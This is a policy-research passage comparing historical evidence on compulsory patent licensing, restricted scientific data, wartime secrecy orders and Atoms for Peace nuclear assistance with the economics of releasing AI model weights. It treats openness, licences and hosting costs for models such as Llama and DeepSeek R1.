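Suppose *N* is $100 million, *W* is $150 million, *S* is $60 million and *c* is $65 million. Even if the company is sure to keep the new invention, developing it gains only $50 million, less than the $65 million cost, so the company doesn't do the research. If a court then opens its old invention and *N* falls to $40 million, the gain from the new invention rises to 110 − 90*p* million dollars, and the research pays as long as *p* is below 50 percent. The order encourages research by reducing what the company earns without a new invention, but only if the company doesn't expect another order soon.

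This assumes that opening the old invention leaves the profits from the new one unchanged. If rivals can use the old invention to make something nearly as good, *W* falls as well. If *W* fell to $100 million, the company would gain only $60 million from its research and would again do nothing.

Acemoglu and Akcigit (2012), in *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation*, work out a similar trade-off for two companies in a research race. Each invention moves a company one step forward, and a bigger lead brings bigger profits. The leader's patent may lapse at any time, in which case the follower copies the technology and draws level. In their simplest version, where the largest possible lead is two steps, a company that is one step ahead makes inventions at the rate

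*x*₁ = *η*₁ − 2*η*₂ + (*π*₋₁ − *π*₋₂)/*φ* − *r*,

or not at all if this is negative. Here *η*₁ and *η*₂ are the rates at which patents lapse for leads of one and two steps, *π*₋₁ and *π*₋₂ are the profits of a company one and two steps behind, *φ* is the cost of research and *r* is the interest rate.

If patents lapse at the same rate *η* whatever the lead, the first two terms come to −*η*, so weaker protection means less research. But if only *η*₁ rises, the leader does more research to reach the safer two-step lead. The company one step behind does less, because it has a better chance of getting the leader's technology without developing it. This is close to Finnegan's "technology insurance policy".

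Acemoglu and Akcigit also modeled a whole economy, in which growth is 1.86 percent a year if patents never lapse. Weakening all patents equally made things worse. The best policy they found raised growth to 2.04 percent. Under it, patents last on average about 17 months for a company one step ahead and about twelve and a half years for a company two steps ahead, and they never lapse for a company with a larger lead.

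Antitrust courts have done nearly the reverse, opening the patents of companies as dominant as Bell and Xerox. In the model, this discourages research by less dominant leaders, who work partly for the prospect of a secure, dominant position. But it discourages them only if they expect the policy, and a surprise order can't change what other companies have already invented. The model's growth figures also depend on assumed values, such as a 5 percent improvement from each invention, so they are more useful for showing how the incentives interact than for setting patent length.

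### German chemists after the confiscation

The American seizure of German patents in the First World War lets researchers test how originators respond when others can use their inventions. After Moser and Voena measured its effect on American inventors, Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015) studied German inventors in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* They used 79,591 chemical patents that the German patent office issued on applications from 1900 to 1930, and divided them into 212 research fields. In 101 of these fields, American companies had licensed at least one confiscated patent.

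The table gives German inventors' average patents per field per year.

| Fields | 1900–1918 | 1919–1930 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With licensed patents | 10.77 | 16.49 | +5.72 |
| Without | 5.05 | 5.54 | +0.49 |
| Difference | | | +5.23 |

Baten and colleagues then adjusted for how many German patents foreigners took out in each field, to allow for scientific breakthroughs and changes in demand. This cut the estimate to 2.97 patents a year, or 28 percent, with a plausible range of about 11 to 44 percent. The adjustment may also remove some of the effect of licensing itself. American licensees who learned from the German patents might have taken out more patents in Germany too, and competition from them is one way licensing could have led the Germans to invent more.

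American companies chose which patents to license, which could bias the result in either direction. If they picked fields where demand was about to boom in both countries, the estimate would be too high. Baten and colleagues think the bias runs the other way, because the Americans favoured war-related chemicals such as dyes and explosives, which German companies had far too much capacity to make after the war. Azo dyes had the most licensed patents, 436, and German patenting in that field fell from about 29 a year to 24.

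To avoid this problem, the economists compared fields where the US had confiscated patents with fields where it had not. The US confiscated every German-owned patent, so the comparison didn't depend on which ones Americans chose to license. German patenting rose by 22 percent in the 167 fields with a confiscated patent, relative to the others, which implies a rise of about 38 percent in the fields with licences. The Germans' own choices could still bias this result, because a field had confiscated patents only if Germans had thought its inventions worth patenting in America, and such fields may have had better prospects anyway.

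Before 1918, annual patenting was already growing faster in the fields with licences than in the others, widening the gap by about 0.2 patents each year. Over the fifteen and a half years between the midpoints of the two periods, that trend would have added about 3.2 patents, slightly more than the whole estimated effect. When Baten and colleagues allowed for the trend, their estimate rose to about 5 patents. But their calculation measures the post-war rise from the trend's level around 1900, rather than from the level it would have reached after the war. There is still some sign that patenting sped up. Between 1918–1921 and 1925, the fields with licences gained 3.7 patents a year on the others, compared with only about 1 under the old trend.

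Some of the new patents were probably not worth much. Keeping a German patent in force cost more each year, so owners tended to drop the less valuable ones. The number of patents that owners kept in force for at least five years rose by 17 percent. The estimates vary between versions of the study. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Innovation?* puts the overall rise at 38 percent and the rise in these longer-lived patents at 25 percent, while the 2017 journal article, *Compulsory Licensing and Innovation*, keeps the overall figure of 28 percent.

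These totals include companies that had never before patented in the fields with licences. Such newcomers accounted for 39 percent of the later German-owned patents there, so the totals could have risen even if the original owners had cut back. Baten and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 50 companies whose patents the Americans had licensed. After 1918, each of these filed 0.42 more patents a year per field with licences, relative to other German companies, a 91 percent increase on their earlier average of 0.46.

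The largest of these companies merged into IG Farben in the mid-1920s, and the economists had to divide the merged company's patents among its former parts according to their pre-war shares. When the years after 1924 are excluded, the rise is 35 percent. The 50 companies were also unusually large, and may have recovered from the war better than smaller ones for reasons unrelated to licences.

So there is little sign that the German originators gave up research, and weaker evidence that licensing made them invent more. They had lost their exclusive rights only in the United States, so Bayer could still stop a German competitor from using its German patents. A company that had to share its inventions everywhere would have had less to gain from the next one.

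### American companies under licensing decrees

The Bell and IBM decrees of January 1956 alarmed the *Wall Street Journal*, which called compulsory licensing "a philosophy that strikes at incentive". Scherer (2007), in *The Political Economy of Patent Policy Reform in the United States*, recalls that he and eight fellow students at Harvard Business School set out to test this claim. They interviewed 22 companies, many of them under licensing decrees, and got questionnaires back from 69 companies that held 45,500 patents. They were surprised to find that the decrees had done little or no harm to research. However, as Finnegan claimed, companies had patented fewer of their inventions and kept more of them secret, especially manufacturing processes.

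Companies under licensing decrees may not be reliable sources on their own research. In 1977, soon after companies began to publish their research spending, Scherer compared the figures and found that companies under such decrees spent more on research, relative to sales, than other companies of similar size in the same fields.

This makes it unlikely that the decrees crippled research, but it doesn't rule out some harm. The government tended to sue companies with strong technology, which may always have spent more on research than their rivals. If a company spent 6 percent of its sales on research before a decree and 5 percent afterwards, while its rivals spent 4 percent throughout, it would still have spent a larger share than they did in 1977.

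In a 2005 dissertation that Scherer describes, Ziv Preis compared research spending over time at companies that settled with the Federal Trade Commission between 1980 and 1999. The results vary widely. In some analyses, research fell significantly relative to sales after the settlements with the greatest impact, though the fall typically reversed after a few years. But 90 percent of the settlements came with mergers, and when a company that spends heavily on research buys one that spends little, its research spending as a share of sales falls even if it cancels no projects.

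Bell kept up its research after 1956, and companies subject to six compulsory licences on drug patents in the 1980s and 1990s showed no uniform decline in patenting or other measures of inventive activity. Drug companies should be more sensitive than Bell to losing exclusive rights, because they depend on patents more than almost anyone. But six cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and a company that loses its exclusive rights to one drug may still expect to keep them for the next.

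### What a rule that companies foresee would do

All of these orders lowered what a company could earn from its existing inventions, but most had little effect on the chance *p* that it would have to share its next one. Baten and colleagues note that people at the time saw the American confiscation as a one-time event, and they warn that companies may invest less if they expect it to happen again. They conclude that compulsory licensing can promote invention only if governments can credibly promise to reserve it for exceptional emergencies.

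Such a promise is hard to make. Once a drug exists, the research money is already spent, and a government can save lives by letting everyone make it. Investors know the same will be true of the next drug.

The United States probably came closest to a standing rule between 1941 and 1959, when courts issued more than 100 licensing decrees. According to Scherer and Watal, these covered 40,000 to 50,000 patents, about 7.5 percent of those in force in any given year. Large, dominant companies had good reason to fear they might be next. Scherer's group asked companies about their research near the end of this period, so its results are some evidence against a large effect on companies that merely feared an order. But most of the decrees allowed reasonable royalties, so the threat was fairly mild, and companies could reduce the risk by avoiding antitrust trouble.

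Economists have also asked managers how weaker patent rights would affect their research. In a British study from 1973, companies expected to cut research by 8 percent on average if every patent in the world were open to licensing at reasonable royalties. Drug companies expected to cut it by 64 percent. Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American companies about having no patents at all, and their answers implied 14 percent fewer innovations overall and 60 percent fewer in drugs. These are guesses about a situation that none of the managers had faced, and drug companies in particular had an interest in making it sound bad. But they are about the effects of a permanent rule, which the historical orders can't show.

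The gap between drugs and everything else probably comes from the cost of copying. In a 1980s survey, 650 American research managers said that duplicating a major new product would typically cost about 65 percent of what the originator spent on research if the product was unpatented, and about 85 percent if it was patented. While the copier is spending that money, the originator is selling the product, cutting its costs and winning customers. The managers rated being first, learning quickly and good sales and service as better protection than patents. Testing a modern drug can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but once the tests have shown that it works, a competitor can copy it for a few million.

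### When the originator chooses to open

Unlike Xerox or Bayer, an AI developer that voluntarily releases its weights presumably expects to gain from sharing. This is most plausible for a company that makes its money from something else, as Meta did when it released PyTorch. But a company that expects to gain from giving away its tools can still keep its best model closed.

Suppose a developer could earn $40 million by selling access to a model, or $60 million in extra cloud business by giving the weights away. It gives the weights away and has more money for research. If the next model would bring in $200 million from paid access but only $90 million in extra cloud business, the developer will keep that model's weights private. Voluntary openness is therefore unlikely to weaken the developer's own research, but it may stop when the models become most valuable.

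A rule that forced developers to publish their weights would raise *p*. Drugs may be a better guide to its effects than copiers or telephones, because a leading model is very expensive to train but its weights cost almost nothing to copy. A developer would still have its head start, its customers and the know-how to build the next model. But drug companies have some of these advantages too, and they still told researchers that they would cut more than half of their research.

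## What happened when science was opened, and when it was kept secret

A patent is a public document, so Bell, Xerox and RCA had already published the inventions that they had to license. Companies can also restrict research by attaching a contract to their data or deciding who may breed their laboratory mice, and a government at war can order an inventor not to publish at all. Economists have measured how each of these restrictions affected later research. Political scientists have studied whether sharing civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s onwards helped countries to start weapons programmes.

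### Celera's genes

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to read human DNA, put its results online for anyone to use. Celera, a private company, started a competing effort in 1998 and published its own sequence in 2001. Academics could read Celera's sequence for free but could not redistribute it, and companies needed a licence for commercial uses. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced the same gene. It had sequenced all of them by 2003, so the restrictions lasted two years at most.

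In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams asked whether those two years made a lasting difference. She compared Celera's genes only with genes that the public project sequenced over the same period. In the early years, public laboratories had often chosen genes they already thought important, which would have attracted more research under any rules. This selection mattered much less once both sides were sequencing at full scale. Williams also checked that the two groups of genes had looked alike to scientists beforehand.

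In a 2010 version of the study, Celera's genes had 35 percent fewer scientific papers by 2009. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to be used in a genetic test, a large difference given that only a few percent of genes had a test. Williams also compared the same genes before and after they became free, so that permanent differences between genes could not affect the result. She estimated the overall reduction in later research and products at about 30 percent in the 2010 version and 20 to 30 percent in the published article.

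If papers arrive at a steady rate, losing 20 to 30 percent of nine years' output means losing 1.8 to 2.7 years' worth. The delay was therefore about as long as the restriction or somewhat longer, and research on the genes had not caught up six years after the restriction ended. By the same method, about four years of earlier access to Bell's patents saved only about one year. One possible reason for the difference is that biologists could choose among thousands of genes. A small nuisance may lead someone to pick another gene, and the first papers on that gene then give other people a reason to study it too.

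The main objection is that scientists who disliked Celera's terms may have studied other genes instead. If so, science as a whole lost much less than 20 to 30 percent, because the loss was only the difference in value between the work they would have done and the work they did. The comparison of genes is therefore better evidence of how research was distributed than of how much was done.

The results also don't show that science would have been better off without Celera. Williams compares Celera's genes with what would have happened if they had always been public, but without Celera some of them would have remained unsequenced until 2003. If nobody could work on a gene before it was sequenced, a gene that was public from 2001 would have nine years' worth of papers by the end of 2009, and a gene first sequenced in 2003 would have seven. A Celera gene had between 6.3 and 7.2 years' worth. On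 these rough assumptions, having the sequence in 2001 with restrictions was worth about as much to later researchers as having it in 2003 without them. Competition from Celera may also have sped up the public project, which would have brought forward research on every gene.

### Why gene patents had no such effect

Celera's restrictions came from contracts and control of a database. Many genes were also patented, and Sampat and Williams studied these patents separately in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019). They matched the exact DNA sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment.

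Patented genes were already more valuable than other genes before they were patented, so a simple comparison could make patents look harmless or helpful even if they discouraged research. The economists therefore compared genes in granted patent applications with genes in refused ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, much as Galasso and Schankerman used differences between judges. With both methods, they found that gene patents had, on average, no sizable effect on later research and products.

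The two findings are compatible because a patent and a database contract restrict different things. Anyone can read the sequence in a published patent application and add it to a public database. A university laboratory can study a patented gene without asking, and the owner often won't sue because it has little to gain. Celera's contract applied to the data itself, so a scientist had to accept its terms before using the data and could not pass the sequence on to colleagues.

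The comparisons also differ. The Celera study compared restricted genes with genes that were free from the start, whereas both groups in the patent study had been through a patent application, which can take years. If the prospect of a patent deterred people from studying genes during that time, it would have affected both groups, and the comparison would not show it. The average effect can also be roughly zero even if a few patents mattered a great deal. Myriad Genetics, for example, used its patents on two genes linked to breast cancer to control testing for them in the United States.

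So the genome results give little support to the idea that permission alone speeds up research, and more to the idea that free access to data does. The effects fall well short of the 50 percent rise in citations that Galasso and Schankerman found when courts struck down patents. But the patents in those cases were valuable enough for someone to go to court over, which was not true of most gene patents.

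### Patented mice

Biologists often study a disease by breeding mice with a particular genetic change. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled two important kinds. One, the OncoMouse, carried a gene that made it prone to cancer. The other used Cre-lox, a technique for switching a gene off in one tissue, such as the liver, while leaving it working everywhere else. DuPont's terms limited how academics could share the mice and gave the company a claim on later commercial discoveries. In the late 1990s the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, reached agreements with DuPont that made the mice easier and cheaper for academics to use. Companies still needed a commercial licence.

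Economists disagree about how this should affect research. Aghion's lecture slides *Économie de la science* (2016) contrast two theories. In the "appropriability" theory, research has a basic and an applied stage and earns nothing until the applied stage is finished. Whoever does the basic work needs a claim on the eventual earnings, so making mice freely available should reduce the supply of new strains. This is essentially Finnegan's argument. The "control rights" theory starts from academics' freedom to choose their own projects. Suppose a strain of mouse could be used to study ten diseases and its owner expects to profit from two. The owner has little reason to make the other eight easy to study, although one of them might lead to something important. If the strain is freely available, academics can choose to study any of the ten.

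Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008) extended the second theory in *Of Mice and Academics*, arguing that openness should also encourage more of the basic work. To test the theories, they linked each engineered mouse to the scientific paper that described it, then used later papers that built on it to track follow-on research. The NIH agreements covered only some of the mice, so they could compare the two groups before and after the agreements.

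Follow-on research using the engineered mice increased significantly after the agreements opened access to them. Murray and colleagues traced this to a substantial rise in the variety of research, not just to more work on familiar questions. In the version published in 2016, they reported that new researchers had entered the field and explored more diverse lines of work. Scientists did not create fewer new engineered mice after the agreements.

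If an owner allows only the obvious projects, the number of papers may hardly fall while the chance of finding something unexpected falls a good deal, so a total count of papers would have missed this loss. The Xerox case was similar, since the companies that got its patents made small desktop copiers, which Xerox had neglected.

The main difficulty is that the opened mice might have become popular anyway. A researcher using Cre-lox has to cross two strains, one that carries an enzyme that cuts DNA and one in which the target gene is marked for cutting. Every new strain of one kind makes the existing strains of the other kind more useful, so use of the technique could have taken off in the late 1990s without any agreement. That growth could account for some of the new users and topics. Other mice make a poor control group because most of them do not depend on each other in this way. The agreements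 also changed several things at once, including the cost of access and the freedom to share, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.

The steady supply of new mice is weak evidence of how companies would respond to openness. Many of these mice were made by academics, who are rewarded mostly through publications, grants and promotion. A widely used mouse helps its maker's reputation even if it earns the maker nothing. A company that makes its money by selling mice could respond quite differently.

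### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

On 1 July 1940 Congress gave the US patent office the power to order an applicant to keep an invention secret, for as long as publication might harm "the public safety or defense". The office then suspended the application, so the inventor could not get a patent either. From 1941, anyone who disobeyed faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Applicants could not appeal, but they could offer the invention to the government and ask for payment later.

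Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, estimates that the office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, on roughly one application in 25. The share was far higher in the most sensitive fields. Among applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, 45 percent in cryptography and 38 percent in radar had been secret. Almost all the orders ended on 30 November 1945, leaving fewer than 800 in force, mostly on nuclear technology.

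Officials tried to keep secret the inventions that mattered to the war or would be useful to the enemy. They seem to have picked well, since patents that had been secret later drew more citations than patents officials had reviewed and left open. This selection would make secrecy look good for an invention in a simple comparison, so Gross compared secret patents by how long they were secret. Secrecy ended for all of them at the same time, so an invention from 1940 could be secret for five years, while one from early 1945 was secret for only a few months. If secrecy discourages follow-on invention, the earlier secret patents should have led to less of it than the later ones, relative to other patents of the same year and technology.

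The middle column of the table covers all secret patents. The last column gives the difference, in percentage points, between secret patents and patents that officials reviewed but left open. It covers only inventors and companies without contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran much of the government's wartime research.

| Year of application | Extra years until the patent was granted | Difference in the chance of ever being cited |
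|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 | −6.5 |
| 1941 | 2.3 | −3.9 |
| 1942 | 1.3 | −1.7 |
| 1943 | 0.8 | +2.1 |
| 1944 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| 1945 | 0.2 | +6.4 |

The secret patents from 1945 did better than the reviewed ones, presumably because officials had chosen important inventions and then barely delayed them. The secret patents from 1940 did worse, even though officials had chosen them in the same way. The gap between the two years is 12.9 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 4 to 22.

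Most of the lost citations would have come soon after the invention. Patents kept secret for less time were more likely to be cited by inventions made three or four years later, but the difference faded after that. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but that later inventors did not permanently forget the secret ones. The orders seem to have delayed work for a few years without ending whole lines of research.

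This result depends heavily on leaving out the OSRD's contractors. Their patents show no such pattern, and for all patents together the gap between 1940 and 1945 is only 3 points, with a range of about −2 to 8. This may be because contractors had a government customer and could ask to share secret inventions with military suppliers. But the people most involved in wartime research apparently coped with secrecy, which is a reason not to treat 12.9 points as the general effect of secrecy.

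The quality of the patents kept secret may also have changed. Officials imposed secrecy on about 25 percent of the applications they reviewed in 1941 and 40 percent in 1945. Their standards may have slipped, which would make the later secret patents worse and hide some of the harm from secrecy, or examiners may have been sending them better applications, which would exaggerate the harm. Gross found no sign of a change in patent length or other features that tend to predict citations. Companies should also have cited their own patents more if quality had risen, but he found no such pattern. A change in quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

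The secrecy orders also affected the companies that received them. Gross found that a company whose wartime applications had all been secret was about 36 percentage points less likely to patent anything in 1951–1955 than a company with almost no secret applications, after allowing for their pre-war patenting. The effect was strongest among small companies and those without OSRD contracts. These companies may have stopped inventing, or kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross thinks research probably fell, because large companies are usually the ones that switch to trade secrets, and the effect on them was weaker.

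Du Pont's product catalogues suggest that secrecy delayed the sale of these companies' inventions. Gross searched the catalogues for new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared in a given catalogue, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups. Finnegan warned that companies lose their reward when they have to share an invention, but they lose even more when they can't sell it at all.

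### Did secrecy keep the knowledge in?

To find out whether secret ideas had leaked during the war, Gross traced the use in print of 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles from 1940 to 1945. Nearly 100 of them came from secret patents. The use of these words in books and in the text of other patents stayed in line with that of other new words until 1945, then jumped. In books, words from patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such jump. Gross concludes that the secrecy orders kept sensitive technology out of public view.

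The patent office's orders may not explain all of the jump in 1945. The government also classified its own research and had other security rules, many of which it relaxed at the end of the war. Some of the jump could have come from official reports and returning scientists who were now free to publish.

A larger gap is that counting words in books is a poor way to measure what a hostile government knows, because spies do not publish what they steal. Gross left out the patents of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, because most of them stayed secret after 1945. Spies passed that project's secrets to the Soviet Union while it was still under way, but a count of words in books would have made the secrecy look successful.

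The study therefore measures the drawbacks of secrecy better than the benefits. It gives evidence that some inventors built less on secret work, and that the public learned little about that work until the war ended. It does not measure how much secrecy delayed Germany or Japan in developing a technology, although the policy's purpose was to delay them.

### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful uses, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. Over the following decades, the United States and other countries supplied reactors, fuel and training abroad. Recipients could use much of this to generate electricity or do medical research, but some of it was also useful for building a bomb. Engineers who learned to run a reactor could work on a weapons programme. Reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, which a reprocessing plant can separate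 for use in a bomb. The enrichment plants that make reactor fuel can also enrich uranium for weapons.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, assembled data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements to transfer nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Help makes a weapons programme cheaper, so a country that already has reactors and engineers may pursue a bomb in response to a threat that would not have justified starting from nothing.

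According to the Rising Powers Initiative, his later book, *Atomic Assistance*, draws on American aid to Iran from 1957 to 1979, Soviet aid to Libya from 1975 to 1986, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq from 1975 to 1981, among other cases. These cases also illustrate the obvious objection that the help could go mainly to countries that were going to start a weapons programme anyway. A government that already wants a bomb has a strong reason to ask for civilian help, because it provides both the technology and an innocent explanation for having it.

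Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked at countries that went as far as building a power reactor. For each country and year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether the country began to pursue nuclear weapons. The numbers of programmes below are calculated from his percentages.

| Power reactor operating or under construction? | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Annual chance |
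|---|---|---|---|
| No | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Yes | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

Countries with a reactor were about two and a half times as likely as other countries to start a weapons programme in a given year. But they started only four programmes, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 8, even if each year is treated as independent. One of the four, Iran's, is also doubtful. Iran began building a power reactor at Bushehr in 1975 but suspended the work during its war with Iraq, which is when it began its weapons programme. If Miller counts only reactors that were already running, one programme remains in 592 country-years, and the annual chance is slightly lower than for other countries.

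Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build with or without a civilian programme. When Miller accounted for this, countries with reactors running or under construction had about 40 percent higher odds of starting a weapons programme, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold. In seven of his nine main calculations, having reactors was associated with a lower chance of starting a weapons programme, but never significantly.

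Among countries that pursued nuclear weapons, those with power reactors were not clearly more likely to succeed. Four of the nine with a reactor running or under construction got the bomb, compared with three of the eight without. The result depends heavily on North Korea, which Miller counts as having had no energy programme because it hid its early reactors and never connected them to power lines. If it is counted as having had one, the success rates become 50 percent with a programme and 29 percent without, which is much closer to the conventional view.

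Miller argues that a civilian nuclear programme, though it gives a country more technical ability to build weapons, also creates political obstacles. Foreign intelligence agencies can watch the programme's purchases, engineers and large buildings, and suppliers usually require inspections. A country that wants to avoid attention may do better without one. In 1983 the CIA saw no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that getting a bomb by the 1990s would depend heavily on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor. Iraq was meanwhile acquiring enrichment technology, largely in secret.

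A country with reactors also has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries produced nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to a group of suppliers with shared export rules. Most countries that broke the rules would therefore have risked part of their electricity supply.

### Why both can be partly right

Fuhrmann studied agreements to provide civilian nuclear help, many of which involved only research and training, while Miller studied power reactors that a country had begun to build. More than 20 countries signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started construction. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, five of the seven countries that Miller lists as having sought nuclear weapons without an energy programme. Miller counts these five as evidence that countries pursue weapons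 without civilian reactors, but in Fuhrmann's data they could be evidence that civilian help encourages weapons programmes, if the help came first.

It is quite possible that early help with research and training made weapons programmes easier to start, and that the inspections and dependence that came with a full energy industry made them harder to continue or less attractive. Miller's own results fit this, since three of the four programmes that started in countries with reactors began before any power reactor was running. But those three cases would also fit many other explanations. In the fourth case, Argentina, a power reactor was already running, but the country may never have intended to build a bomb.

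Both authors also measured what governments did rather than what they could have done. Japan, Sweden, Germany and other countries learned to run nuclear industries and did not pursue a bomb afterwards. In this report's terms, the capability diffused to them without the harm. But a country with reactors, engineers and separated plutonium could build a bomb much sooner than one without them if it changed its mind, and a count of past weapons programmes captures little of that risk.

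### Data, materials, findings and equipment

What recipients needed besides the thing that was opened differed greatly between the cases.

| Case | What was opened or withheld | What users still needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome | Data | An ordinary biology laboratory | 20 to 30 percent less later work on restricted genes |
| Engineered mice | Living materials | A laboratory that could keep and breed mice | More research, by new people and on more varied topics |
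| Secrecy orders | Findings | The skills and equipment to build on them | Fewer follow-on inventions, outside government research |
| Atoms for Peace | Equipment with training | Bomb material and a weapon design | Disputed |

The clearest gains came from data and materials that scientists could use almost at once. A biologist can start planning an experiment within a day of receiving a DNA sequence or a protein structure predicted by the AI system AlphaFold, and a lab can easily breed more mice from a single pair. Scientists didn't need factory visits like the ones Kilby and Iwama relied on to make transistors. However, the users of the sequences and mice were mostly trained scientists with laboratories and grants, so these cases are weak evidence about people without such resources.

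The secrecy orders withheld much more than Celera did, since outsiders could not see the inventions even for a fee. It is therefore a little surprising that the measured harm is not larger and more consistent. One reason may be that wartime engineers had other ways to learn, including the government's own research network. The studies also measured different outcomes, so we cannot tell which restriction did more damage by comparing a 30 percent fall in papers with a 13-percentage-point fall in the chance of a citation.

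Nuclear assistance is more like Bell's transistor licence than a public database. Suppliers provided equipment and training, but they also chose the recipients, could attach conditions such as inspections, and could later stop delivering fuel. Someone who publishes a gene sequence online has no such control over the people who download it. If Miller is right that inspections and the threat of sanctions restrained governments, his results are reassuring only about technologies with similar controls.

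Atoms for Peace is also the only one of the four where researchers tried to measure whether sharing led to something dangerous. They had very little evidence, only about fifteen weapons programmes in half a century, and a judgement about Iran or North Korea can noticeably change the answer. Even if reactors raised the annual chance of starting a programme by 40 percent, from 0.20 to 0.28 percent, we would expect only about 0.6 additional programmes over 780 country-years. No statistical test could reliably find an effect that small, yet one additional country with nuclear weapons could matter more than all the other effects of the policy.

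## How releasing an AI model differs from licensing a patent

In 1955 an engineer could read Bell's patents in a library but needed a licence to sell products based on them. Patents are only a minor obstacle for someone who wants to build a competitor to Claude, Anthropic's closed model, so an order that only made Anthropic license its patents for free would do little to help. The newcomer would still lack Claude's weights, source code and training data, which Anthropic does not publish, and would need a great many specialised chips and a team that knew how to use them.

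### What protects a frontier model

In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide an AI system into eight components, each of which can be more or less open. These are computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing instructions the developer adds to what the user types), operational controls and records, the application people use, and the people who build the system. They want policymakers to stop treating a model as simply open or closed.

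Computing power and people are the most important items on the list for a comparison with patents, because a developer cannot publish them. A lab could receive every file that Anthropic owns and still be unable to train the next Claude. Nvidia and Google dominate the design of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies essential machinery. In some regions, connecting a new data centre to the electricity grid takes five to seven years.

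The list is less helpful for working out who gains from a release, because it groups items by type rather than by what the recipient can do with them. For example, it puts technical reports and usage logs together under operational records, although a good report on training methods could be far more useful to a competitor than usage logs.

Xerox could use its patents to sue IBM over a copier that IBM had developed itself, but a closed AI developer that relies on secrecy usually cannot stop a competitor that finds the same method independently. Unlike a patent, a secret has no fixed expiry date. It lasts until somebody else works it out or leaks it, so the time saved by releasing a model depends on how soon others would have had an equally capable one.

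Permission still matters somewhat, because weights usually come with a licence. The Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone use its R1 model commercially, modify it, and train other models on its outputs. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 prohibits certain uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Few companies besides Meta's largest competitors have that many users, so the clause resembles Xerox's refusal to license its direct rivals. It probably hinders Meta's competitors much less, since they can train their own models.

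*Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that such terms are also harder to enforce than a patent. Xerox could look for infringement by buying a competitor's copier and taking it apart, but Meta cannot see what somebody does with Llama on a private computer.

### What each kind of release conveys

The table rates five things a developer can offer by how much each helps with the four levels of capability. The ratings are judgements, and each row assumes the developer offers nothing else.

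| Release | Using | Adapting | Reproducing | Surpassing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on methods | No | Little | Much, for a well-equipped lab | Much, for a well-equipped lab |
| Training code | No | Little | Much, for a well-equipped lab | Some |
| Training data | No | Some, for other models | Much, for a well-equipped lab | Some |
| Final weights | Yes | Yes | A little, by distillation | Some |
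| Paid access | Yes, while it lasts | As far as the developer allows | A little, by distillation | Little |

Someone who copies a model's weights still cannot reproduce the model, because nobody can repeat the whole training process from weights alone (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). Reproducing it takes the training code, which sets out how the model learns, and the data it learns from. Developers of open-weight models often withhold both. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Meta's Llama models come only with inference code, which runs a finished model. BLOOM, from the BigScience project, came with its weights, data and training code, though with some restrictions on use.

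A release called "open source AI" may not include all this. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) explains that the Open Source Initiative's widely used definition accepts "sufficiently detailed data information" in place of the complete data, and that people still dispute this choice.

Raw text alone would be of limited help to a competitor, because Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, is already free to everyone. The developer's contribution is selecting the data, and Nobel and colleagues note that developers often filter it with smaller models that outsiders cannot inspect. A lab that received the finished dataset could train on it again but would not know how to choose the data for a better model.

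### Use can start on the day of release

Kilby needed a year to eighteen months to set up equipment for making transistors, even after Bell's lessons. Running a downloaded model requires only enough hardware and the inference code, which usually comes with the model.

The hardware can be expensive to buy, but it is easy to rent. A hypothetical model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up 400 gigabytes. Five chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could just hold it, and eight would leave room for the calculations. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, eight cost $24 an hour, or about $17,500 for a month of continuous use. A small company could try the model for an afternoon for less than $100.

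Adapting an open-weight model is also far cheaper than training one from scratch. A healthcare company, for instance, can train it further on its own medical records and decide whether to share the result.

In this respect, releasing weights is more like giving away transistors than freeing the transistor patents, except that each recipient can make perfect copies for almost nothing. We should therefore expect much of what people build on open weights to come from outside AI, just as many later inventions that cited Bell's transistor patents came from other fields.

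The first uses of an open model will therefore probably come much sooner than the transistor's did, but the large economic gains are less certain to come sooner. A hospital can download a model in a day, but it still has to test the model, connect it to patient records and retrain staff. Ding's argument about electricity, which took decades to raise productivity, applies to these slower steps.

### Why a leading competitor may learn more from a paper

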